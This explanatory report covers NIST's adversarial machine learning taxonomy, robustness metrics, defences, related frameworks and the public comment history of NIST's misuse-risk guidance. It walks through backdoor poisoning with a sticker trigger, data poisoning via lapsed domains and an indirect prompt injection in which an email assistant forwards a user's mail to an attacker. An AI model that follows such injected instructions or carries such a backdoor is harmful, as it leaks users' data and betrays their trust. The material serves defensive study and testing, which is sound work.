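# Standards and measurement tools for the adversarial robustness of AI models

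## What adversarial robustness means and who writes guidance on it

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which an AI model keeps its intended performance under adversarial attack. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI model or system fail or misbehave through its inputs, training data or surroundings. In a standard example, a driverless car finds its lane partly from the lines on the road, so someone who paints misleading marks at a junction could make it veer into oncoming traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency within the Commerce Department, used this example in January 2024 to introduce its guidance on such attacks.

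Roads also have bad markings that nobody put there on purpose, such as worn paint and old lines that repair crews left beside new ones. Engineers can estimate how often these will mislead a car by driving it a long way and counting the errors. If one stretch of road in a million causes an error, accidental failures will be rare. But an attacker who finds the pattern that caused the error can paint it repeatedly at a junction of their choosing. A low average error rate is therefore weak evidence about attacks, and a test of adversarial robustness has to look for the worst case that an attacker could bring about.

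How bad that case is depends on the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The painter wants the car to cross the centre line, which is harder than getting it to stop, and can change the road surface but not the camera or the software. A white-box attacker can see the model's internals and calculate which marks will shift its output most. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, so they have to find marks by trial and error, or work them out on a similar model and hope they carry over. NIST also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. A robustness figure has no meaning without a threat model, because a car that copes with every painted line may still fail if someone has tampered with its training images.

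### Kinds of attack

The painted junction is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. Another example is marking a stop sign so that a car's software classifies it as a speed limit sign. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, or the model itself during development, so that the model learns something harmful. Alina Oprea of Northeastern University, who co-wrote the January 2024 guidance, said that controlling a few dozen training samples, a very small share of the whole set, can be enough. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, or trojan, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so the model still passes ordinary tests.

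In a privacy attack, the attacker queries a model to learn about its training data or its workings. The attack can succeed without the model giving a wrong answer, so measuring accuracy does not detect it. What the attacker learns may help with a later evasion attack.

Two more terms came into use with chatbots, and people often confuse them. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is an attack, usually against the user, that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from the user's task. Agent hijacking is prompt injection that leads an agent, meaning a model that can act by sending messages or running programs, to take harmful actions. The vocabulary has changed over time. In January 2024, NIST's closest category to prompt injection was "abuse" attacks, in which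 the attacker corrupts a legitimate source that an AI system then takes in. Six months later SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, listed NIST's main categories as evasion, poisoning and "oracle" attacks, the last being roughly what the January text called privacy attacks.

### Measuring robustness

Suppose an image classifier, a model that assigns each picture to a category, labels 950 of 1,000 pictures correctly. A tester then attacks every picture, and the classifier labels only 400 correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of test items it gets right without an attack, is 95%. Its robust accuracy, the share it gets right under attack, is 40%, which is 55 percentage points lower.

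The exact definitions need one more piece of notation. Let f be the classifier, let xᵢ be a test picture and yᵢ its correct label, and let S(xᵢ) be the set of all versions of xᵢ that the threat model allows the attacker to produce, including the untouched original. Then:

- clean accuracy is the share of test pictures for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ;
- robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ).

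S(xᵢ) includes the original picture, so a picture that the classifier gets wrong without an attack also counts as wrong under attack. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, and the 400 pictures classified correctly under attack are all among the 950 classified correctly without one.

Many papers instead give an attack success rate, which can be calculated in several ways. The attack turned 550 correct answers into wrong ones. That is 58% of the 950 pictures that the classifier first got right, or 55% of all 1,000 pictures. A tester who also counts the 50 pictures that were wrong before the attack will report 60% of the 1,000. All three calculations are legitimate, so a 55% in one paper and a 60% in another may describe identical results.

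With chatbots and agents the gap can be much wider, because an attacker can try again. For example, if an attacker tries each of 100 forbidden requests ten times, 50 of the 1,000 attempts might succeed, spread over 30 of the requests. The success rate would then be 5% per attempt but 30% per request, and the per-request rate is the one that matters to an attacker willing to keep trying.

The harder problem lies in the word "every" in the definition of robust accuracy. Even a small picture has far more permitted alterations than a computer could try one by one. Testers therefore run some particular attack, which is a method of searching for a harmful alteration, and when the search comes up empty they count the picture as robust. A better search might have found something. The measured figure can overstate the true robust accuracy on those pictures, and it cannot understate it as long as the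 attack keeps to the threat model. It is an upper bound. If next year's attack breaks another 100 of the 400 surviving pictures, the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 30%, and it was at most 30% all along. (A mathematical proof that no permitted alteration changes the answer gives a lower bound, but such proofs are available only for some models and some threat models.)

Defences can make robustness even harder to measure because they can disrupt an attack's search for errors without removing the errors. Many white-box attacks follow the gradient, the direction of change in the input that increases the model's error fastest. If a processing step in front of the model scrambles the gradient, an attack written for the undefended model may find nothing. Measured robust accuracy then rises sharply, although the harmful alterations may still exist. Testers therefore need to use adaptive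 attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the specific defence being tested. Even then, the result partly reflects the testers' skill and time, which is a problem when the testers also built the defence.

NIST said in its January 2024 announcement that no foolproof method yet existed for protecting AI from misdirection, partly because training sets are far too large for people to monitor and filter. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST computer scientist who co-wrote the guidance, added that theoretical problems in securing AI algorithms remained unsolved and that anyone who said otherwise was "selling snake oil."

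### Robustness, security and safety

NIST published the first version of its most general document on the subject, the AI Risk Management Framework, in January 2023. The framework is voluntary advice for organisations that build or use AI. It divides risk management into four functions, named govern, map, measure and manage. It also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Two of them are being "valid and reliable" and being "secure and resilient". The other five concern safety, fairness, privacy, accountability backed by transparency, and whether people can understand how the system reaches its results.

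Adversarial robustness falls under two of the seven headings on that list rather than having its own, which is one reason documents on it have such varied titles. NIST treats robustness in general, the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances, as part of being "valid and reliable". It covers altered inputs and data poisoning under "secure and resilient". A resilient system, in this usage, withstands unexpected adverse events or degrades gracefully when it cannot. Security includes resilience as well as the means to avoid, protect against, respond to and recover from attacks, and to keep data confidential and systems available.

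Robustness is distinct from safety and security, so robustness figures measure less than people tend to assume. A driverless car illustrates the differences. A safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A car that pulls over and stops whenever the lane markings look odd may be safe, but it is not robust, because anyone can stop it by painting on the road. A car designed to follow other vehicles too closely is robust but unsafe if it keeps doing so whatever an attacker tries. A thief who copies the car's model from the manufacturer's servers breaches its security without changing its robustness, but gains white-box knowledge that makes the next attack easier.

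### Guidance, standards and law

The framework also gives no pass mark. NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, and it has no power to fine a company that ignores its advice. (NIST does write some computer security standards that bind federal agencies, and a government buyer can put NIST guidance into a contract, but most of its work on AI is guidance in the plain sense of voluntary advice.)

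A standard is a specification that experts sent by companies, governments and others negotiate in a standards body until they reach consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) work worldwide through national members and publish their AI standards jointly as ISO/IEC standards. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) admits companies directly. The members of CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, are the national standards bodies of European countries. Following a standard is voluntary too, unless a law or contract requires it. In practice, a standard tends to constrain organisations more than guidance does, because it usually states requirements that an auditor can check and a customer can demand.

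The European Union connects its laws to standards through harmonised standards, which the European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or ETSI to write in support of a particular law. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but it then has to show by other means that it complies. A technical committee's wording about robustness can therefore carry legal weight in Europe, whereas a similar sentence from NIST is a recommendation.

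### The US package of July 2024

On 26 July 2024, NIST released a package of guidance and testing software, 270 days after President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order had required NIST to help with the testing of AI models. SC Media reported that the package had five parts. Dioptra 1.0.0 is free software that measures how far attacks degrade a model, and it supports the "measure" function of the risk framework. A draft on managing the risk that people misuse powerful general-purpose models was open for public comment until 9 September. The other three parts were final versions of earlier drafts. One covered 12 risks of generative AI, with more than 200 suggested actions, another covered secure software development for generative AI and other powerful models, and the third set out a plan for international cooperation on AI standards.

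Publishing the guidance and the testing tool together made sense, because advice to "test for robustness" is hard to follow without a tool, and testers need to know which attacks matter to use one well. However, NIST had built Dioptra to measure attacks on image classifiers, while the documents released with it dealt mostly with generative models. The documents were voluntary, so companies had no duty to follow them even before President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025.

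### From "AI" to "super intelligence"

The misuse-risk draft came from the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a centre within NIST for testing advanced AI that has since changed its name twice. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), issued on 3 June, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In it, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre stayed within NIST, and security remained central to its work. The Commerce Department gave it six tasks, including writing guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems, making voluntary testing agreements with developers, and checking foreign systems for backdoors. It was also to represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which sets it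 somewhat apart from the European approach.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order covers correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that old rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress.

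In the meantime, SI means whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, namely a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The term is easy to misread because AI companies generally use "superintelligence", written as one word, for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Under the federal definition, a car's lane-finding software and a modest image classifier are both SI. The term "SI" in a federal title therefore suggests when the document appeared, but not how capable the systems in it are.

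Usage remains mixed. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, describe an internal cable that applies the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but exempts legal language and historical records. In early December, Giella still found both terms on several agencies' websites. California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) is the agency's old topic page on AI under a new heading. It was last modified the day after the signing and still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" by that name.

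NIST's testing centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters had used the name by 12 October in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. The centre's official tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, are the six from June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST's running list of announcements includes all three of the centre's names. The document numbering has also changed, from numbers such as NIST AI 800-3 and 800-4 to NIST SP 2400-801 for a draft of 24 November 2026. The draft's announcement, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), invites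 comments until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is the extra ability that people gain at a task from a model's help, and "SI-driven" means only that the help comes from AI.

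## NIST's classification of attacks, from 2019 to 2026

The new name and numbering now also apply to NIST's main reference work on attacks, a taxonomy that classifies attacks on AI, lists defences against each and defines the field's terms. NIST has issued it five times: as a draft in 2019, a new draft in 2023, finished editions in January 2024 and March 2025, and another draft in November 2026.

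### The drafts of 2019 and 2023

The taxonomy began as a draft that NIST never finished. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019) reviewed more than a dozen surveys of the field and merged the surveys' terms into one scheme. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on models that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Tabassi worked at NIST, and the other four authors at the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government.

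Tabassi and colleagues laid the scheme out like a risk assessment, with separate branches for attacks, defences and consequences. Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attack and defined them by the attacker's goal. The new scheme separated the two because the outcome also depends on the defences and may not be what the attacker intended. For example, someone who paints markings on a junction to send a car across the centre line may only make it stop.

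The attack branch of the 2019 draft included poisoning during training, and evasion and "oracle" (privacy) attacks on the finished model. The list that SC Media gave in July 2024 is odd because it matches this draft rather than the edition that was current at the time.

NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2020. The NCCoE, the NIST cybersecurity centre that ran the consultation, was still reviewing them in December 2020. In March 2023 NIST withdrew the draft and replaced it with a new one by Oprea and Vassilev (2023), also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The finished version, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2024), followed in January 2024. Its keywords include generative models, chatbots and large language models (models that learn from text and produce it), none of which were keywords in the 2019 draft.

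### How the 2025 edition sorts attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) first separates predictive from generative AI. Predictive models, such as image classifiers and spam filters, output a label or a number. A generative model produces new content, such as text or pictures. For each type, the report classifies attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

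| | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Training or deployment | Training (including later fine-tuning) or deployment |
| Goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise | The same three, plus misuse |
| Capabilities | Control of training data, labels, test inputs, the model or its source code; sending queries | Control of training data, the model or outside resources that it reads; sending queries |
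| Knowledge | White-box, grey-box or black-box | White-box, grey-box or black-box |

An availability attack stops other people from using the system properly. One kind, the energy-latency attack, does this with queries alone. An integrity attack makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of what it should. Misuse, which includes jailbreaks, means getting around the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs. A grey-box attacker knows part of the system, for example the model's architecture but not its parameters (the numbers it learned in training).

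In 2025, NIST added an index that gives each class of attack an identifier. For example, evasion is NISTAML.022, and model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model to learn its parameters or architecture, is NISTAML.031.

### Two attacks, step by step

Vassilev and colleagues identify BadNets, from 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. To see how such an attack works, suppose a company trains a classifier to recognise road signs using photographs from the internet. An attacker adds pictures of stop signs that have a small sticker on them and are labelled as speed limit signs. The classifier learns to associate the sticker with speed limits.

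The system is predictive, and the attack starts in training. The attacker must also put the sticker on a real sign at deployment, so they need control of both training data and test inputs. Only backdoor attacks require this combination. The attacker's goal is an integrity violation, because the classifier still identifies ordinary signs correctly. If the false pictures had ruined its accuracy on every sign, this would have been an availability attack.

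The class depends on who labels the pictures. If the attacker can set the labels, the attack is backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). If the company's staff set them, the attacker needs a "clean-label" backdoor (NISTAML.021), which usually takes more poisoned samples. In either case the attacker may know nothing about the model's parameters, although knowing more could help them choose a better trigger.

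For example, a user might have an assistant, built on a language model, that reads and sends their email. An attacker sends the user a message containing an instruction to forward certain emails to the attacker's address. When the user asks for a summary of the day's email, the assistant reads the instruction and follows it.

This system is generative, and the attack happens entirely at deployment. The capability is control of a resource, since the attacker can put text where the model will read it. They do not need an account with the assistant, or any knowledge of its parameters. The goal is a privacy compromise, and the index has a specific entry for it, "compromising connected resources", NISTAML.039. The broader technique is NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection. (NIST adds "indirect" because it also uses "prompt injection" for instructions that users themselves type to override the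 developer's.)

The same email could instead tell the model to send copies of the message to everyone in the user's contacts, which would be an integrity attack that spreads like a worm. If it told the model not to use the search function, it would be an availability attack. All three attacks work because a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

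Classifying the attacks also helps show where a defence could go. The sign company can in principle inspect its pictures before training, but the assistant's developer has no such checkpoint because anyone can send an email. It makes more sense to limit what the assistant can do after reading one.

### Defences and their limits

The 2025 edition catalogues defences as well as attacks, and its assessment of the defences is mostly discouraging. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers publish defences after testing them against weak attackers, and others then break them with stronger attacks. They cite one study in which researchers got past ten methods of detecting altered inputs and another in which adaptive attacks defeated 13 defences.

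NIST considers three defences against evasion promising. Adversarial training adds inputs altered by an attack, with their correct labels, to the training data. Randomised smoothing takes the model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input. Formal verification checks the model's behaviour mathematically. The first two tend to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, while formal verification takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large models.

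To defend against backdoors, a developer can search the training data for suspicious samples, try to reconstruct the trigger, or inspect the finished model. Most of these methods were built for image classifiers with a fixed trigger, like the sticker. Filtering the data works better when the attacker has poisoned a large share of it, which a careful attacker will avoid. A developer cannot distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data without some assumption about the attack.

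Prompt injection has no complete defence either. Developers can train models to rank some instructions above others, filter what the models read or run a second model to detect attacks. Since all of these can fail, the authors suggest designing applications on the assumption that an injection will succeed. For the email assistant, that could mean using one model to read incoming messages and allowing only another, which never sees the raw text, to send email.

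Robustness also competes with other things a developer wants. Models tuned only for accuracy tend to be less robust, and models tuned for robustness may be less accurate and less fair. Vassilev and colleagues explain the choice with Pareto optimality. An option is Pareto optimal if no available alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. Consider three versions of a classifier:

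- Version A has a clean accuracy of 95% and a robust accuracy of 40%.
- Version B has 88% and 60%.
- Version C has 86% and 55%.

B is better than C on both measures, so neither measure gives a reason to choose C. The choice between A and B depends on how likely attacks are and how much harm an error does, so it can't be settled mathematically. A paper that reports only B's 20-point gain in robust accuracy would omit its seven-point loss in clean accuracy.

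Cryptographers can prove that some systems are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms. Vassilev and colleagues also cite a result showing that if a language model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. In June 2026, NIST announced a further proof, which extends Gödel's logic to AI and supports continuous monitoring and updating. Vassilev and colleagues still consider testing worthwhile, because it can block many routes of attack and raise the effort that an attacker needs.

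Real attackers may not need much effort, however. In one reported case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake pages that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation. A defence tested only against gradient-based attacks could therefore miss the ones that people actually use. The sample leaves out any pages that fooled the detector completely, so it cannot show how common sophisticated attacks are.

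### What changed between editions

Much of what NIST has added to its classification since 2019 concerns generative AI. The January 2024 edition had a category of "abuse" attacks for generative systems. The 2025 edition replaces it with "misuse" and places indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy. NIST said it restructured the generative AI section to reflect newer technology and the ways businesses use it.

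*AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (Vassilev, 2025), a set of slides, lists supply chain attacks, agents and benchmark datasets among the other updates. A supply chain attack reaches a model through something its developer obtained from someone else, such as a dataset or a ready-made model. The 2019 draft covered poisoning, but its classification of attacks had no heading for supply chain attacks.

Many large datasets are lists of links rather than collections of files, so an attacker can buy a lapsed web domain on the list and replace what is there. According to Vassilev, an attacker may have to poison as little as about 0.001% of the data, or 10,000 documents in a billion. As a basic check, a dataset's publisher can issue a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each file. Anyone who downloads the file can then tell whether it has changed, but not whether it was harmful to begin with.

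Ready-made models are harder to check. Vassilev and colleagues report that a backdoor in one can survive both fine-tuning by its new owner and extra safety training. In the slides, Vassilev calls it meaningless to scan a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, but still recommends scanning downloaded models before use. A scan cannot find a backdoor in the weights, but it may catch hidden code that some file formats allow a model file to run when someone opens it.

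The 2025 edition has only a short section on agents. It explains that agents inherit the weaknesses of the models inside them, and that tools make the consequences worse because a hijacked agent can run code or send data out. It describes security research on agents as at an early stage.

NIST published a new draft, again titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), as SP 2400-102 on 9 November 2026. Comments are due by 18 December. According to NIST's bulletin of the same day, the draft focuses on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", meaning AI agents, and on defences against those attacks. The version from 20 months earlier had only a short section on agents. The new draft has a separate index of agent attacks alongside the general one.

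NIST attributes the draft to a literature review, conversations with experts and its own specialists' research. In the bulletin, it does not credit any particular change to public comments. The 2025 edition lists almost the same three sources, so the list does little to explain why a given agent attack is in the new index. That edition does thank commenters and calls their suggestions essential to improving the document.

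Vassilev's slides describe the taxonomy as maintained annually, but the first two finished editions came out 14 months apart, and the next draft followed 20 months later. Agents in particular can change a lot in that time, so a tester who relies on the current edition may not find the newest attacks in it.

### What a shared vocabulary does for testing

The index mainly helps testers by letting them state exactly what they covered. Suppose a supplier reports that its email assistant "passed prompt injection tests". The supplier may have tried only instructions typed by the user, which NIST classes as direct. If the supplier cites NISTAML.018 but not NISTAML.015, a buyer can see that nobody tested malicious emails. Vassilev says one purpose of the index is to allow precise references, and expects it to help companies build products that check compliance.

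In June 2025 NIST noted an error on the page where the index begins. The text of the 2025 edition also uses two identifiers, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017, that are missing from the index. NISTAML.015 appears under three different goals, so a tester who cites it must also say whether the attack was meant to steal data, change the output or stop the service.

The classification also does not specify how to test a model. NISTAML.022 identifies evasion, for example, but does not set how far the attacker may alter a picture, which attack the tester should run or how many pictures to try. Vassilev and colleagues list existing benchmarks, including HarmBench for jailbreaks and AgentDojo for agent hijacking, but do not require any of them. They complain that results are routinely impossible to compare because papers use different assumptions and methods.

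Like NIST's risk framework, the taxonomy sets no threshold for acceptable risk. It also deliberately leaves aside how an organisation should decide whether to use a system, given the known attacks and the weakness of the defences. Vassilev calls the taxonomy "a foundational standard" in slides, but the 2025 edition disclaims any legal force. A product that checked "compliance" with the taxonomy could confirm that a supplier had considered each class of attack, but not that the supplier's system resisted any of them.

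### MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list

Security teams often use two other classifications, which are organised differently. MITRE, whose staff co-wrote the 2019 draft, maintains ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. This public knowledge base organises attacks by the attacker's tactics, such as reconnaissance, gaining access and getting data out, and by the techniques used for each. It also contains case studies of real incidents and of demonstrations by researchers.

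Vassilev and colleagues draw on several of these cases. In one, researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection system by training an imitation of its model and using what they learned against the real one. NIST's scheme classifies this as evasion. ATLAS describes it as a sequence of steps, which is more useful to a defender who wants to know where the attack could have been noticed or interrupted.

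OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. Its Top 10 for applications built on large language models is written for developers. The 2025 list puts prompt injection first and includes "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task needs. Excessive agency has no counterpart among NIST's classes because it is a design fault, not an attack. OWASP has since published a separate list for agents, and Vassilev reported in 2025 that NIST was working with OWASP's generative AI project on agent security.

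A researcher using NIST's index would record the malicious email as an indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy through a connected resource. An investigator using ATLAS would trace how the email arrived, how its instruction took effect and how the stolen emails were sent out. A developer using the OWASP list would look for the prompt injection and ask why an assistant that was summarising emails had permission to forward them.

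The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises all three for covering only "slices" of the problem, which ranges from harmful outputs to agents that collude. Cisco was promoting its own framework, although two people who co-wrote NIST's 2025 edition also worked there. The criticism of coverage is fair, since NIST explicitly leaves conventional attacks on the surrounding computers to other taxonomies. But a wider classification would not make test results easier to compare, because testers would still have to agree on which attacks to run and how to count successes.

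## How public comment changed two pieces of NIST guidance

The effect of public comments is easier to trace in two other NIST projects than in its 2025 taxonomy, for which NIST thanked commenters but did not show what their comments had changed. AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models, has two drafts that readers can compare practice by practice. For the Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's general cybersecurity advice to AI, the agency has explained how it wants to respond to more than 1,400 comments.

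### The procedure, and how much of it the law requires

NIST usually develops guidance in roughly this order:

1. It announces the idea and asks for early views, through a concept paper, a request for information or a "pre-draft call for comments". NIST (2026) issued one of these calls in August for a revision of its security requirements for internet-connected devices.
2. Sometimes it publishes a preliminary draft, to get views on the direction and content before it writes a full one.
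3. It publishes an initial public draft.
4. For some documents, it also places a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, with a deadline and a docket number for comments.
5. The public comments, often for 45 days. Workshops and online meetings may take place before, during or after this period.
6. NIST staff revise the text and publish either another draft or the final version.

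Most of the public comment process for voluntary guidance is custom rather than law. When an agency makes a binding rule, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to publish the proposal, take comments and consider them, and a court can strike down the rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Non-binding guidance is exempt from these requirements. Another statute requires NIST to let the public comment on the security standards and guidelines it writes for federal agencies, but NIST doesn't have to follow the comments or answer them one by one.

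In *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document* (2025), the Federal Register notice for the second draft of AI 800-1, NIST promised to post all relevant comments that arrived on time, but did not promise to reply to them or explain its changes. It warned that it might not consider late comments. It also refused any comment submitted with a request for confidentiality, so a company could not support an objection with secret test results.

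### What AI 800-1 asks of developers

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the first draft of its misuse guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, as part of the July 2024 package. An expanded second draft with the same title followed in January 2025.

Both pieces of guidance take their definition of a dual-use foundation model from President Biden's executive order. Such a model is broadly trained, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. These tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automating powerful cyberattacks. A model meets the definition even if its safeguards stop users from using those abilities.

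The January draft sets seven objectives for developers:

1. Identify how people might misuse the model, before developing it.
2. Plan how to manage that risk.
3. Protect the model from theft and other unauthorised access, if necessary.
4. Measure the risk by testing the model's capabilities and its safeguards.
5. Mitigate the risk before releasing the model.
6. Monitor for misuse after release and respond to it.
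7. Disclose how the organisation manages the risk.

The objectives are divided into 20 practices, each with recommendations and a list of records that could show whether the developer followed it. For the first objective, a developer writes "threat profiles" that each describe an attacker, the harmful task, how the model would help and the damage that could result. A threat profile is close to a threat model with the consequences added.

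Practice 4.2, on red-teaming safeguards, deals most directly with adversarial robustness. The developer gives the red team a definite goal and a measure of success. The goal may be something a real attacker would want or, where that would be dangerous, a safer substitute. The substitute must be at least as easy as the real task, taking the safeguards into account, so that if the red team fails at it, an attacker with the same means would probably fail at the real task too.

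The red team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would, and the developer should compare the team's expertise, time and resources with an attacker's. A company may be able to pay for only two weeks of testing, while a determined attacker could spend a year. To make up for such gaps, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests giving the team extra access to the model or splitting a complex task into parts. It also suggests considering every level of access an attacker might have, from sending queries to holding the model's parameters, and finding the lowest level at which the team succeeds. Separately testing the bare model, the model with safeguards and the finished product can show where the protection comes from.

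The developer then records the team's goal, expertise, access, time and degree of success. These records give readers much of the threat model they need to interpret the result. US AISI did not set a success rate that would count as safe or a minimum number of attempts. It instead recommended that developers consider a "margin of safety", because attackers keep learning how to get around safeguards after a model is released.

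### What changed between the drafts

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the announcement of the second draft, credits "thoughtful feedback" from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and civil society. It lists five main updates: marginal risk, open models, the supply chain, advice on evaluation, and appendices on specific dangers.

Most of the new material is in appendices. The main text grew from 17 pages to 21, while the appendix on chemical and biological misuse takes up 16. That appendix divides attackers into states, organised violent groups, individuals with advanced scientific training, and lone actors or small groups with little expertise. It also advises developers to work with the government, which knows more about real threats. Another appendix covers cyberattacks. According to a footnote, some cross-references to the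 main text may not match, which suggests that the centre was in a hurry. The centre released the draft on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration.

The appendix on evaluation sorts tests by setting (from written questions to a physical laboratory), by grading method and by how closely they resemble real misuse. Its most useful part explains what conclusions a result can support. If a model cannot find security flaws in short pieces of code that experts consider much easier than real software, that is good evidence that it could not attack real software. But finding those flaws does not show that the model is dangerous, so the developer then needs a harder and usually more expensive test.

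Marginal risk is the risk with a model available minus the risk with existing tools alone. The July draft already told developers to compare a model with the alternatives open to an attacker, and the January draft makes that comparison part of its scope. The comparison stops developers from treating as a new danger something that anyone could find with a search engine, but it can understate the total increase in risk when releases come in quick succession. If an attack succeeds 10% of the time with existing tools and 12% with a new model, and each of the next four models adds another two percentage points, the success rate reaches 20%. Each developer can still report an increase of only two points, because each model joins the baseline for the next.

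Anyone can download the parameters of an open model, so its developer cannot monitor every user or withdraw the model. The July draft recommended that these developers look for other ways to detect patterns of malicious use. The January draft drops that recommendation, though an appendix suggests keeping a channel for reports of misuse and working with the platforms that host the model. The January draft also adds that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources. A new section on the supply chain gives suggestions for eight groups other than the original developer, including cloud providers, app stores, outside researchers and the public.

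The practices themselves also changed, and in several places they ask less of developers.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Set a threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to mitigations, and consider the organisation's risk tolerance |
| Claim that misuse is unlikely | Justify it by verifying that a well-resourced red team fails | Evaluate whether such a team can succeed |
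| Choice of red team | Rely on independent outside experts | Choose a team able to do the task, with independence as one factor |
| Lifespan of results | State the period to which they apply | Consider what may become public about getting around the safeguards |
| Risk not adequately managed | Decide whether to modify, delay or cancel the release | Decide whether to modify or delay the release |

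None of these changes is in NIST's list of main updates. There are reasonable arguments for some of them. A numerical threshold means little if nobody can measure the risk accurately, and a small developer may struggle to hire outside experts. But the July wording put the burden of proof on the developer, who could not call misuse unlikely until a capable team had tried and failed. Under the January wording a developer can run a weaker test with its own staff and still claim to have followed the practice. (An appendix to the January draft does still list stopping development as an option when no other safeguard is enough.)

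### What commenters asked for

Commenters disagreed most about how demanding the guidance should be. In its *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade body with nearly 400 members, wanted US AISI to admit how limited the measurement of misuse risk still was. It also wanted practices labeled "aspirational" where US AISI had no technical guidance to offer, and objected that the draft treated all dual-use models alike.

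US AISI partly addressed this comment. It did not label individual practices, but it acknowledged in a footnote that the science may not allow developers to meet some objectives fully, in which case the practices only help them make progress. It also wrote that developers could meet the objectives in a manner "they deem appropriate and proportionate to the risks".

By contrast, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), a civil-liberties group, urged NIST to work with other agencies towards enforceable standards rather than rely on voluntary guidelines alone, according to a summary of its comment. NIST has no power to enforce AI guidance itself, so it could not have granted this request simply by changing the draft. It instead emphasised that the guidance is voluntary, changing "guidelines" to "voluntary guidelines" in the document's opening sentence.

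Developers of open models seem to have done better. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and research organisations that promotes open AI, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. This is the group's own account, but it fits the changes to the text.

Other submissions were about what the guidance left out. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) for a way to report incidents after release and for attention to multi-agent systems, where misuse can spread from one agent to the next. In July, the practice on reporting misuse covered only employees and contractors. In January, US AISI extended it to the public, which matches the first request. The main text still has no advice on multi-agent systems.

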